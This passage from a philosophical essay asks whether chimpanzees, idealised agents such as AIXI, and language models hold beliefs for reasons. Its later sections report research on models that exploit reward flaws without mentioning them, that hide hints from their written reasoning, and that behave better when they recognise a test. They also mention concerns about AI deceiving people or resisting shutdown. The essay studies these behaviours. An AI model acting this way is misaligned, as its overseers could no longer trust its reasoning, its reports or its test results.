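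Hampton (2019) goes further and suggests that monkeys sometimes introspect private mental states. The monkeys' choices are compatible with all three accounts. The experiments establish that macaques are sensitive to how good their memories are. This is more than the gazelle needs, but it doesn't require the thought "I have forgotten". The rats may be sensitive only to the noise.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, hid food in one of two cups and let chimpanzees choose a cup. They then offered to swap the chosen cup for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees accepted more often when a screen had blocked their view of where the food went. A chimpanzee could make this trade by thinking only that the food might be in the other cup, without the thought about its own guess that the title suggests. The experiment therefore also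 supports the claim that animals are sensitive to evidence, and in particular to how much of it they have.

### Conflicting views and misleading sources

Uncertainty can also come from conflicting evidence. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great Apes and Human Children Rationally Monitor their Decisions*, let great apes choose between two boxes, one of which held a larger reward. As Melis and Monsó describe the procedure, each ape looked through a window in each box and chose one. The experimenters then turned the boxes round to reveal other windows. Sometimes these contained lenses that made the rewards look bigger or smaller, so the new view contradicted the old one. Before making a final choice, the apes could look into the boxes from above, and they were more likely to look when the two views conflicted.

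Melis and Monsó acknowledge that the apes didn't need thoughts about evidence to do this. An ape that sees a big grape and then a small one in the same place may become unsure which box has the bigger grape, and look again. So the experiment supports the claim that apes are sensitive to evidence, including evidence too weak or mixed to settle a question.

Carla Krachun and colleagues (2016) tested whether chimpanzees can discount a misleading appearance. They offered a choice between a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Every chimpanzee passed. The chimpanzees did less well when a mirror made a group of grapes look more numerous or a filter changed the apparent colour of a box, though some passed those tests too. Melis and Monsó take this as evidence that chimpanzees can think "the grape only *seems* small", which would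 be a thought about evidence.

Niederl and Virányi offer a simpler explanation: after a few disappointing choices, a chimpanzee could learn to avoid whichever grape looked bigger in the boxes. In their earlier paper, Melis and Monsó had thought a similar rule unlikely, because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to choose the smaller of two rewards in order to get the larger one. Sheba's trouble with the two dishes of sweets supports them. But even if the chimpanzees understood the lenses, they could have thought "big grapes look small behind that glass". Like the thought Peacocke's boy has about how a board looks, this is a thought about how things look, and it needn't be about the chimpanzee.

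Other researchers have studied animals that get misleading information from each other or from people. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth (1988) used hidden loudspeakers to play recordings of one vervet monkey's "wrr", a call that signals another group nearby, when no other group was there. The listeners learned to pay less attention to that monkey's wrrs. They also paid less attention to the same monkey's "chutter", a different call with a similar meaning, but still responded to other monkeys' calls. Melis and Monsó find this suggestive, because the monkeys seem to have applied what they learned about one call to another. But they also point out that the monkeys didn't ignore the chutter completely.

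Akiko Takaoka and colleagues (2015) ran a similar experiment with dogs. A person pointed to a container that held food, then repeatedly pointed to an empty one, then pointed correctly again. By the last stage, the dogs tended not to follow her. In another experiment, a new person did the pointing in the last stage, and the dogs followed her, so they hadn't simply grown tired of the game. Niederl and Virányi argue that the dogs may have distinguished the two people because they associated only one of them with disappointment. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* (2025) likewise points out that when young children and animals prefer a reliable informant, it is often unclear whether they are assessing reasons or relying on associations. The dogs' behaviour therefore supports the claim that they are sensitive to evidence. The vervets' behaviour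 is slightly better evidence that they were thinking about a source, because it extended to another call, but a monkey might also associate a familiar voice with false alarms.

### Chimpanzees on Ngamba Island

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious experiments so far. There were five, all at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each. A researcher put a piece of apple in a box and gave the chimpanzee a clue. The chimpanzee chose a box, got another clue, and could then change its choice. Seeing the apple through a transparent side was strong evidence, while hearing a rattle or seeing a few crumbs was weaker (ScienceAlert).

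In the first two experiments, the clues pointed to different boxes, and the researchers varied which clue came first. Chimpanzees tended to switch their choice if the weak clue came first and to keep it if the strong clue came first. A 2026 conference talk, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, reports that there were 15 chimpanzees and that, in both experiments, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand times if the order made no difference.

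So the chimpanzees weren't always following the latest clue, which would have made them switch in both orders, or always keeping to their first choice, which would have made them switch in neither. But they might have looked for the strongest clue and ignored everything else. To test this, the researchers added a third box with no clue, and then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none, so they had kept the weak clue in mind even though the stronger one had outweighed it.

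The fourth experiment tested whether the chimpanzees merely counted clues. Sometimes the researcher shook the same box twice, so the chimpanzee heard the same piece of apple rattle again. At other times, the chimpanzee heard a second piece drop into the box. It was more likely to change its mind after hearing the second piece drop. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* presents this as an ability to tell new evidence from redundant evidence.

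There may be another explanation, though. *Chimps Can Revise Beliefs When Confronted With Conflicting Evidence. Can You?* (Luntz 2025) describes what seems to be the same experiment, and says it set strong evidence of one treat against weak evidence of two. Suppose the sounds leave a chimpanzee only 60% sure that there is any apple in the box. A 60% chance of two pieces would still yield 1.2 pieces on average, which is more than the one piece in plain sight. A chimpanzee might therefore switch because it wants more apple, without becoming any surer that the box contains some. It would still have to understand that the new sound meant a second piece, but this is a matter of knowing what different sounds indicate.

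The researchers also compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. A simple model of this kind would give each clue a weight. Suppose that seeing apple in a box multiplies the odds that it is there by 20, and hearing a rattle multiplies them by 4. With two boxes and no other information, the odds start at 1:

- Rattle in A, then apple visible in B: the odds in favour of A go up to 4, then down to 4/20 = 0.2, so the chimpanzee should switch to B.
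- Apple visible in A, then rattle in B: the odds in favour of A go up to 20, then down to 20/4 = 5, so it should stay with A.

Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* reports that the chimpanzees almost always made the choice that a rational-choice model predicted. Luntz gives a lower figure, saying they made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other, or about 67% to 75% of the time. Either way, they did much better than the simple rules would predict. But the calculation above is only about apples, rattles and boxes, so the fit with such a model is good evidence that chimpanzees weigh clues sensibly, but not that they think about the clues as evidence.

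### Evidence about the evidence

The fifth experiment comes closest to testing for thoughts about evidence. According to the 2026 talk, 22 chimpanzees took part. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or, in the control condition, a completely transparent screen. In the other version, the chimpanzee heard a rattle, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't.

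The chimpanzees were much more likely to switch after the picture than after the transparent screen, and after the stone than after the leaf. The effect was similar for sight and sound. The leaf is a good control because a chimpanzee can't eat it either. If the animals had simply lost interest in a location where they saw something disappointing, they should have switched after the leaf too.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude from their experiments that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence explicitly, "within a reflective process". Jan Engelmann, a co-author, told 404 Media that he takes the chimpanzee to be thinking that it believed food was in there because it heard the food, but that the stone defeats this evidence, so it has to give up its belief. Schleihauf made a stronger claim to ScienceAlert, saying that reflective responsiveness means "you're really aware why you hold certain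 beliefs" and that the experiment is evidence of this capacity. On her description, the chimpanzee has thoughts about itself as well as about evidence.

But the chimpanzee might only think that there is a stone in there, so the stone made the noise. Suppose that the apple is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Suppose also that A has a 10% chance of containing a stone, wherever the apple is, and that it rattles whenever it contains an apple or a stone. When A rattles, the probability that the apple is in A becomes

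1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91

Then the experimenter takes out a stone. A would have rattled with or without the apple, so the noise is no longer evidence for either box, and the probability that the apple is in A goes back to 0.5. Even crumbs next to B would then make B the better choice. If the experimenter takes out a leaf instead, the probability stays at 0.91, because a leaf would not explain the noise. An animal that made these adjustments would switch after the stone and stay after the leaf, as the chimpanzees tended to. It would need to represent apples, stones, leaves and noises, but not its own beliefs. Like the harbour program with its broken camera, it might not even need to represent the noise as evidence.

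Niederl and Virányi raise a different worry in a footnote. They think the new information overrides the chimpanzee's earlier evidence rather than undermining it. Whether they are right depends partly on what the chimpanzee assumes about the boxes. If it assumes that each box contains only one thing, finding a stone in A shows that the apple isn't there. The chimpanzee would then be like the child who looks for her toy in the red box and finds the box empty, and nobody thinks that the child has to reflect on her evidence.

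A third box would help to decide this. After box A rattles and the experimenter takes a stone out of it, the chimpanzee could choose between A, B and C, with no clue about B or C. If the stone only undermines the clue, the chimpanzee should choose A about as often as B or C. If the stone counts as evidence against A, it should avoid A. With only two boxes, the chimpanzee may switch to the other box in either case.

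Christopher Krupenye, an animal cognition researcher who wasn't involved in the work, said that it "goes a long way towards suggesting" that chimpanzees might be capable of active reflection, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Chimpanzees Weigh Evidence to Make a Smart Choice*. He told Scientific American that he is agnostic about what such reflection would contain, and that chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. His caution is sensible, because a chimpanzee that pictured a stone bouncing around in the box could discount the noise without picturing a belief.

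The first four experiments support the view that animals are sensitive to evidence and to fine differences in its strength. The fifth supports the view that they think about evidence, if understanding what else could have produced a clue counts as thinking about evidence. None of the experiments gives much support to the view that animals think about themselves. Like Davidson's man with the empty pocket, the chimpanzee can explain what it finds without thinking that it had been wrong.

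### Who was wrong

The 2026 talk also reports an experiment, again with 22 chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee chose one of two locations, with or without evidence, and a competitor then chose the other, also with or without evidence. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when it couldn't see what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it.

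To respond in this way for the right reasons, a chimpanzee might have to compare its own position with somebody else's. But the comparison in the talk changes two things at once, so a chimpanzee that ignored the competitor and switched more often when it had no evidence of its own would produce the same difference. The result is also statistically weak, since a difference of this size would occur by chance about four times in a hundred.

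Chimpanzees can use what they know about seeing to predict what others will do. Karg and colleagues (2015) let them try out two containers whose lids looked alike from the outside, though only one was see-through. When competing with a person for food, the chimpanzees preferred to steal from the container with the opaque lid. Melis and Monsó think this choice involves a thought about what evidence the competitor will have. If so, the chimpanzee could have that thought without ever thinking about its own evidence.

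An experiment could test this in the opposite direction, from others to oneself. Chimpanzees would watch a partner wearing a visor choose between boxes. The partner would always choose correctly when wearing a blue visor but would often be wrong when wearing a red one. The chimpanzees would never have worn either. Later, a chimpanzee would choose between the boxes while wearing a visor whose colour is visible only from the outside, then take it off and find that it was red. On other trials, it would wear the blue visor and its partner the red one.

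If the chimpanzee has only learned to associate red visors with wrong boxes, it should become less sure of its choice on both kinds of trial. If it understands that a red visor misleads whoever looks through it, it should doubt its choice only when it wore the red visor itself. To do this, it would have to keep track of which view was its own, much as the quay robot needed an entry for itself on the shared map. Because a red visor would never have misled the chimpanzee before, it couldn't have learned this doubt from its own mistakes, so the test would avoid Niederl and Virányi's objection.

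Even then, the chimpanzee might be thinking only about what it saw through the visor, not about its belief. To test whether it thinks about its belief, the experimenters would have to let it see the food clearly but give it a reason to distrust its memory. Suppose it watches partners see clearly where the food goes, hear a loud noise, and then choose the wrong box. Later, it sees where the food goes, hears the same noise, and can either choose a box or take a smaller, certain reward. On some trials it would have to choose a box, so that the experimenters could check whether the noise had harmed its memory.

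If the animal's memory was as good as ever on those trials, but it took the smaller reward when that was available, Carruthers couldn't explain this by saying that its belief was weak. The animal might instead have learned that food moves when there is a noise, but then it should also refuse to choose when only its partner hears the noise. If it refused only after hearing the noise itself, and never when it could still see the food, that would be good evidence that it was doubting its own memory.

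## Whether artificial systems hold beliefs for reasons

Designers can sometimes prevent an artificial system from thinking about itself by leaving it out of everything it represents, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. Researchers have defined an ideal agent that doesn't represent itself and proposed another system that comes close. Language models are harder to classify, partly because people disagree about whether they have beliefs at all.

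### An ideal learner outside its world

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody could build it, because it would need unlimited computing power, but researchers use it as a standard for real systems. It works as follows:

- At each step, AIXI chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output.
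- A program that is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more.
- AIXI discards every program whose output differs from what it has actually received.
- It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, according to the programs that are left.

Suppose AIXI controls the red light at the harbour mouth and gets pictures from the cameras. One program, 100 bits long, predicts that ferries always wait when the light is on. Another, 103 bits long, predicts that they wait except on Sundays. AIXI initially gives the shorter program eight times the weight of the longer one, but discards the shorter one as soon as a ferry sails past the red light on a Sunday.

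*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, whose only contact with the game is through the screen and the buttons. He may not know which game he is playing, but he doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses for two reasons. First, its hypotheses are programs that receive actions from outside, so they can predict what will happen if a light is turned on, but they contain nothing that chooses whether to turn it on. Second, a computer could run any of these programs but not AIXI itself, which has to weigh infinitely many of them, so none of the programs can contain an exact copy of AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that the mind is separate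 from the physical world.

An agent like AIXI running on a real machine could still learn a lot about that machine. In the discussion of Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), one commenter imagines an AIXI agent that runs on several linked machines in different places. The agent could learn that whenever someone destroys one of them, it can no longer receive information from that place or act there. Another commenter replies that the agent couldn't treat the machines differently from a helpful ally. According to another comment on the problem, Hutter expects such an agent to form a model of itself by watching its actions through its camera. This seems right about the agent's body. The agent could learn that a certain crane moves whenever it sends a certain signal, but none of its hypotheses could identify a machine as what decides to send the signal.

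Bensinger objects that AIXI can't directly represent a world without itself. A critic answers that AIXI's hypotheses are models of whole universes, which can easily leave the agent out. In a sense, all of them do, and AIXI can't represent the difference between a world that contains the thing choosing its actions and one that doesn't.

This limits what AIXI can have evidence about. It can have evidence that its camera is broken, because some of its programs describe cameras that break. But if it reads about the overheating computer in the north tower, it can only use this to predict what that computer will display, not to doubt its own conclusions. The ideal AIXI doesn't need to doubt them, since it never miscalculates. A real approximation would sometimes miscalculate, and if it kept AIXI's way of forming hypotheses, nothing it observed could count as evidence that it had miscalculated.

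### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Researchers have designed versions of AIXI that avoid some of these limits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, so its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

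Suppose the coastguard runs an exact copy of the harbour program at the other end of the channel. The original AIXI would not treat turning on its own light as evidence about the coastguard's light, because its hypotheses take actions only as inputs. An agent that predicts its own actions would treat it as good evidence that the other light is on too. Meulemans and colleagues apply this to a game in which two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each copy would do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. An agent will cooperate if it takes its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice.

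It is less clear that such an agent represents its actions as its *own*. It predicts a sequence in which actions and observations alternate, and it explains both by the same rules. Anscombe's people, who use "A" to report their own actions, might likewise predict what A will do without thinking of A as themselves. But the agent's predictions also affect which action it takes, much as the survey launch's entry for its own hull affects the rudder. If that effect is enough for the launch to represent its own body, the agent may represent itself in an equally modest sense.

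Predicting one's own actions also causes problems. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that can take either five dollars or ten. If it is certain that it will take the five, it assigns a probability of 0 to taking the ten. To calculate how likely an outcome would be if it took the ten, it would have to divide by that probability, which gives 0/0. The original AIXI doesn't have this problem because it assigns no probabilities to its own actions.

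Wyeth and Hutter find a different problem with the most direct repair, which treats actions and observations as one long sequence to predict. They consider an environment that sends each action back to the agent as its next observation. The pattern is simple, but for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably certain of it. These sequences are so irregular that no computer could produce them. The agent might never choose them itself, and a mathematical adjustment removes the problem in environments that involve no chance. Still, adding the agent to its own hypotheses can make it worse at learning about everything else, so it would be surprising if this step alone turned the causes of its beliefs into reasons for them.

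### Explaining the world without acting on it

AIXI has no model of itself, but it has a goal, which is to get as much reward as possible. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system without goals, called Scientist AI. They worry that a very capable system with its own goals might deceive people or resist shutdown, so they want one that explains the world without trying to change it.

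The proposed system has two parts. A *world model* produces theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a probability based on the available data. An *inference machine* uses these theories to answer questions, such as how likely it is that the channel is blocked, given that a 200-metre carrier has lost its steering in a strong wind. It would estimate the probability and keep nothing in memory for the next question. Its design includes no lasting goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation.

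Bengio and colleagues also want the system to distinguish what is true from what people say. Suppose the harbour master writes "channel clear" in his log every morning, whether or not he has looked. A system that imitates human writing would learn to predict this entry. Scientist AI is supposed to treat the entry as something to explain, and one possible explanation is that the harbour master wrote it without looking. It should be able to assign a probability of 0.99 to "he will write that the channel is clear" and a much lower probability to "the channel is clear".

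Predictions can affect what they are about, as when a forecast changes how people vote, and this makes it harder to leave the system out of its own model of the world. To avoid this problem, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in a world where Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. But to consider such a world, the system needs some representation of Scientist AI. This could be like the equipment list's entry for the overheating computer, which doesn't include the fact that the program runs on that machine. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do and then carrying out its answers. If the user also fed in new observations, the system could become aware of its situation.

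### What the philosophical views imply

Neither design, as described, meets Korsgaard's or Marcus's requirements. AIXI can't notice that it is inclined to believe something, and Scientist AI is not supposed to. Even if Scientist AI learned to print "I give this a probability of 0.9", Marcus would say it had merely read this off its output.

Scientist AI comes closer to what Sellars and Davidson require. Bengio and colleagues want it to learn how far to trust its own outputs, which would give it some of the information about reliability that Sellars demands of a speaker. It would also represent people as saying false things, and perhaps as believing them, so it might have the concept of belief, even in Roskies's strong sense. But it might never apply that concept to itself. Davidson's argument depends on the believer being surprised to find it was wrong, and the inference machine doesn't remember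 its earlier answers.

McDowell wants a thinker to be able to examine her reasons. People could ask Scientist AI why each step of an explanation is justified, and it could answer without mentioning itself. Boghossian would ask whether it had drawn its conclusion *because* the premise supported it. Scientist AI might estimate a high probability that the carrier's position supports the conclusion, but as the tortoise's regress shows, that estimate could be another output that doesn't connect the premise with the conclusion.

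AIXI and Scientist AI are strong candidates for having reasons for their beliefs on views like Sylvan's, where competently treating facts as reasons is enough. AIXI weighs everything it has observed, and Scientist AI is meant to consider every plausible explanation of its data. One objection is that thermostats would then have reasons too. Hurley answers it by requiring flexibility and the possibility of mistakes, and both systems avoid the objection at least to the extent that this answer works. Peacocke would still ask whether they have conscious experiences, though a system that learns only from reports might not need perceptual reasons.

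A separate question is what Scientist AI believes. Like the harbour program, it might give a blocked channel a probability of 0.905 if someone mentions only a camera's report, and 0.5 if someone else adds that the camera is broken. The two people have asked different questions, so the inference machine has not changed a belief. The world model's theories are better candidates for beliefs, since the system keeps them and uses them as premises. But they only lead the system to answer questions, and many philosophers think beliefs must also guide action.

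### Whether language models have beliefs

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of writing to predict what comes next in a text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Unlike AIXI, it produces many sentences with "I" in them. But even if none of these sentences expressed self-knowledge, the model might still have beliefs about Paris or ships.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether the models are disposed to act on those states. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from each of the main theories of representation. An earlier experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) gives an example of evidence for such representations. They trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The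 training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's internal states came to encode which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers changed this internal board, the model tended to predict moves that were legal on the changed board. This is strong evidence that the model did not rely only on which moves usually follow which.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about action inconclusive. The pilot's belief that the channel is blocked explains her stopping the ferry only if she also wants to avoid a collision, and it is hard to say what a language model wants. Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but that further training usually gives it some. If so, an assistant that answers the public's questions may be a better candidate for having beliefs than the model its developers started with, even though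 both learned most of their information from the same texts.

Inferentialists object for a different reason. They think that a belief's content depends on its place in a network of inferences, and that people are answerable for the inferences they make. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom develops this view from Sellars's work. When the pilot asserts that the channel is blocked, she commits herself to whatever follows from it, including that the ferry has to wait. Others can ask her for reasons, and if she has none, she ought to withdraw the assertion. A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things makes no such commitment.

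Unlike a parrot, a language model that has written that the channel is blocked will usually write that the ferry has to wait, and it will withdraw the first statement if a user points out a mistake. An inferentialist can reply that training has only made some sentences likely to follow others, and that withdrawing a statement when challenged is part of the same pattern. The model often loses track of what it said when a conversation ends, so it is hard to see how it could be committed to any of it.

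This objection points to a real difference, but it is unclear what the difference is. Children also learn to withdraw statements because adults correct them, and they probably do not understand at first what a commitment is. Brandom thinks people create commitments by treating each other as committed. If so, a model might become answerable partly because people began to keep records of its statements and hold it to them, though it would also have to keep track of other people's commitments. The objection is then a reason to examine a model's place in a community, but not to deny that its internal states respond to evidence.

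### Measuring competing answers inside a model

Steinmetz Yalon, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for such responses in Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. They chose factual questions that the models could already answer correctly, then added a false claim to the prompt. For example, they might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. The model wrote out some reasoning before giving a final answer.

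To find out which answer was stronger inside the model, the researchers used its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it calculates for each piece of text. They copied a hidden state into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the last word of the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in that hidden state. They repeated this for many hidden states across the written reasoning, and called the share in which an answer was present its *dominance*. If Paris is present in 60% of the hidden states and New York in 20%, Paris leads by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. For the factual questions, the median lead of the true answer was:

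| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

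A negative number means that the false answer was stronger. Mentioning the false answer had a much smaller effect than claiming it was true, so the models weren't just echoing a word from the prompt. When the sources contradicted something the model had got right without them, an anonymous Reddit post had about four fifths of the effect of an encyclopedia. The post reduced the true answer's lead by 0.67 in Gemma and 0.34 in Llama, while the encyclopedia reduced it by 0.85 and 0.41.

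The final answer usually matched whichever answer was stronger inside the model. To test whether this strength affected the answer, the researchers repeatedly added a hidden state containing only the losing answer to the model's calculations while it was reasoning. They counted a trial as a success if this made the losing answer more likely relative to the other, even if the model's choice stayed the same. On the factual questions, they succeeded in 66.7% to 85.4% of trials, depending on the model and on which answer they strengthened, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

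The results were similar but mostly weaker for sentences such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", in which the model has to identify what "it" refers to. Strengthening the losing answer succeeded in 67.3% to 82.6% of trials. However, information about the source made little difference to which answer was stronger, perhaps because the sentence mentions both answers.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that something inside the models responds to claims in the prompt and helps to determine the answer. It is less clear that it is a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs as representations of concepts, such as Paris, but one can't believe Paris, only that Paris is the capital. Someone who reads a long argument that New York is the capital of France will think about New York a lot without believing the conclusion. Averaging over all of the model's reasoning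 gives brief mentions less weight, but it doesn't fully separate considering an answer from accepting it. The success of the intervention is some evidence of acceptance, since what one accepts should affect one's answer more than what one merely considers.

### Whether the models could tell which answer was stronger

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether a model could report how strong an answer was inside it. They labelled low, medium and high strengths 1, 2 and 3, and gave the model 30 prompts with the correct label for each. They told it that the labels were scores for its own "brain activation", but didn't explain what the numbers meant. They then had it label at least 810 other prompts.

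Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. On the factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%, depending on which answer's strength they had to label. On the sentences with pronouns, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time and Llama 34% to 35%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers also inserted a hidden state containing the false answer without changing the prompt's text. On the factual questions, Gemma then labelled the false answer's strength "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%. The researchers concluded that models can often monitor their own beliefs.

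Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that one could work out the labels from the prompts. They trained simple classifiers on half of the original experiment's 900 factual prompts and tested them on the other half. The classifiers' only input was two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", as the model represents them before any layer has processed them. This input contained no information about what happened inside the model while it was answering. The classifiers were right 48% to 57% of the time, at least as often as the models.

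Singh and colleagues suggest that the frequency of the names might explain this. A model was probably trained on far more text about France than about an obscure Japanese guitarist, so a false claim about France may have less effect on it. Anyone who noticed that the labels varied with how famous the names were could then predict many of the labels without looking inside the model. The models' success is therefore poor evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues use a strict definition of introspection, which requires both information that isn't available from the input and a representation of one's own states.

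The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the classifiers learned from 450 prompts and the models from only 30. But a language model has already learned a lot about which names are common, so it might need fewer examples to find the same pattern. The retest covers only the factual questions. Singh and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment in which Gemma's labels changed after the researchers inserted a hidden state, but they point out another possible explanation for that result: if Gemma derived its labels from the names, then changing how it represented one of the names would change its labels too.

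The retest undermines the claim that these models monitor their own beliefs, but not the other two claims. The prompt still affects which answer is stronger inside the model, and strengthening an answer still affects what the model is likely to say. If these internal states are beliefs, then like the harbour program, the models respond to evidence about the world, but this experiment provides no good evidence that they also represent their own states.

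### Reasons a model has and reasons it gives

Unlike the harbour program, language models can also *state* reasons. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not reflect why they give the answer they do.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or hidden data about the question that contains an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

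The researchers also trained models in settings where they could get a high reward by exploiting a flaw, such as a hint pointing to a wrong answer that the scoring system counted as correct. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Suppose a model switches its answer to A because of the professor's remark, but writes two paragraphs of chemistry in support of A and never mentions the professor. The professor's opinion is some evidence for A, so if the model has beliefs, it may have a good reason that it doesn't report. If the chemistry made no difference to its answer, the model has also reported a reason that isn't why it believes A. The pilot did the same when she cited the carrier for a belief that rested on her horoscope.

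However, the chemistry may still have influenced the answer, even though the model didn't mention the hint. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings only after they had made it, so their explanations couldn't have influenced it. A model writes its reasoning first, then predicts each word of its answer from the text so far, including that reasoning. The hint might have led the model to produce arguments for A, and those arguments might then have led it to answer A. To check this, researchers could replace the chemistry with an equally long argument for B while leaving the hint in place. If the model still chose A, its stated reasons probably had little influence.

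It is harder to tell whether the hint was a reason for the model or merely a cause. The hint might affect the answer only because the letter A appears next to the word "answer", much as air pressure moves a barometer's needle. Researchers could test this by adding that the professor was answering a different question. A model that treated the professor's opinion as evidence should then return to its original answer, while one that merely responded to the letter should still choose A. The test doesn't rely on what the model says about its reasons, so it would also work on a system that had never learned to say "I believe".

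## Self-knowledge and situational awareness in language models

Unlike the harbour program, language models often produce statements about themselves, for example that a particular company made them, that they suspect a test, that they tend to be cautious, or that they aren't sure of an answer. These statements can rest on at least four different abilities, most of which don't involve thinking about one's own beliefs, though people often call all of them self-awareness.

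### Four abilities

Each ability calls for its own kind of test question. For a model called Llama 3.1, the questions might be:

- Stating facts about the model of that name: "Which company developed Llama 3.1?"
- Applying such facts to itself here and now: "If you are a Llama model, answer in French. Otherwise, answer in English."
- Predicting its own behaviour: "If someone asked you to name an animal, what would be the second letter of your answer?"
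- Representing its own internal states: "Apart from the words in it, did anything affect how you processed the last sentence?"

None of these abilities guarantees the next. A model can learn from news articles who developed Llama 3.1 without knowing that it is Llama 3.1, just as Perry knew that a shopper was making a mess before he realised that he was that shopper. A model that knows what it is may still be bad at predicting what it will do. And a model may predict its behaviour without representing any internal state. For example, it could predict the second letter of its answer by working out that it would say "otter" and noticing that the second letter is "t", which is a fact about the word rather than about the model's internal state.

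Representing one's own internal states comes closest to what Korsgaard and Marcus require, but it covers more than they have in mind. A model might be able to report that something had disturbed its processing, or which of its parts was most active, without being able to report any of its beliefs.

### Recognising a test

In AI research, situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its current circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. Researchers began to measure it systematically with the Situational Awareness Dataset, introduced in *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai et al., 2024). The dataset has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, which test, among other things, whether a model can recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, tell whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user, and follow instructions that depend on what it is.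 All 16 models tested did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below a human baseline on some tasks. An overall score on such varied questions is hard to interpret, because a model could raise it just by learning more facts about language models.

Whether models can tell when they are being tested matters most in practice, since a test is misleading if a model behaves well only when it recognises one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. Given one random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

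People can often recognise that a transcript comes from a test of a language model, because many tests have familiar features, such as four labelled options or a company director who has left his password in an email. A model that has read many such texts can also recognise them by their wording. By itself, this is a judgement about the transcript and takes no more self-knowledge than telling poems from recipes.

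A model may also conclude that it is being tested right now, which is different from labelling a transcript as a test. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that the model recognised many of its safety tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. This suggests that such recognition can affect what a model does.

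Even so, the model may not represent itself. The prompt it is processing is always its own, just as the quay robot's sensor could only give information about that robot's path. So "this is a test" can make the model careful without the further thought that it is the one being tested. It would need that thought only if the information could equally well be about another system.

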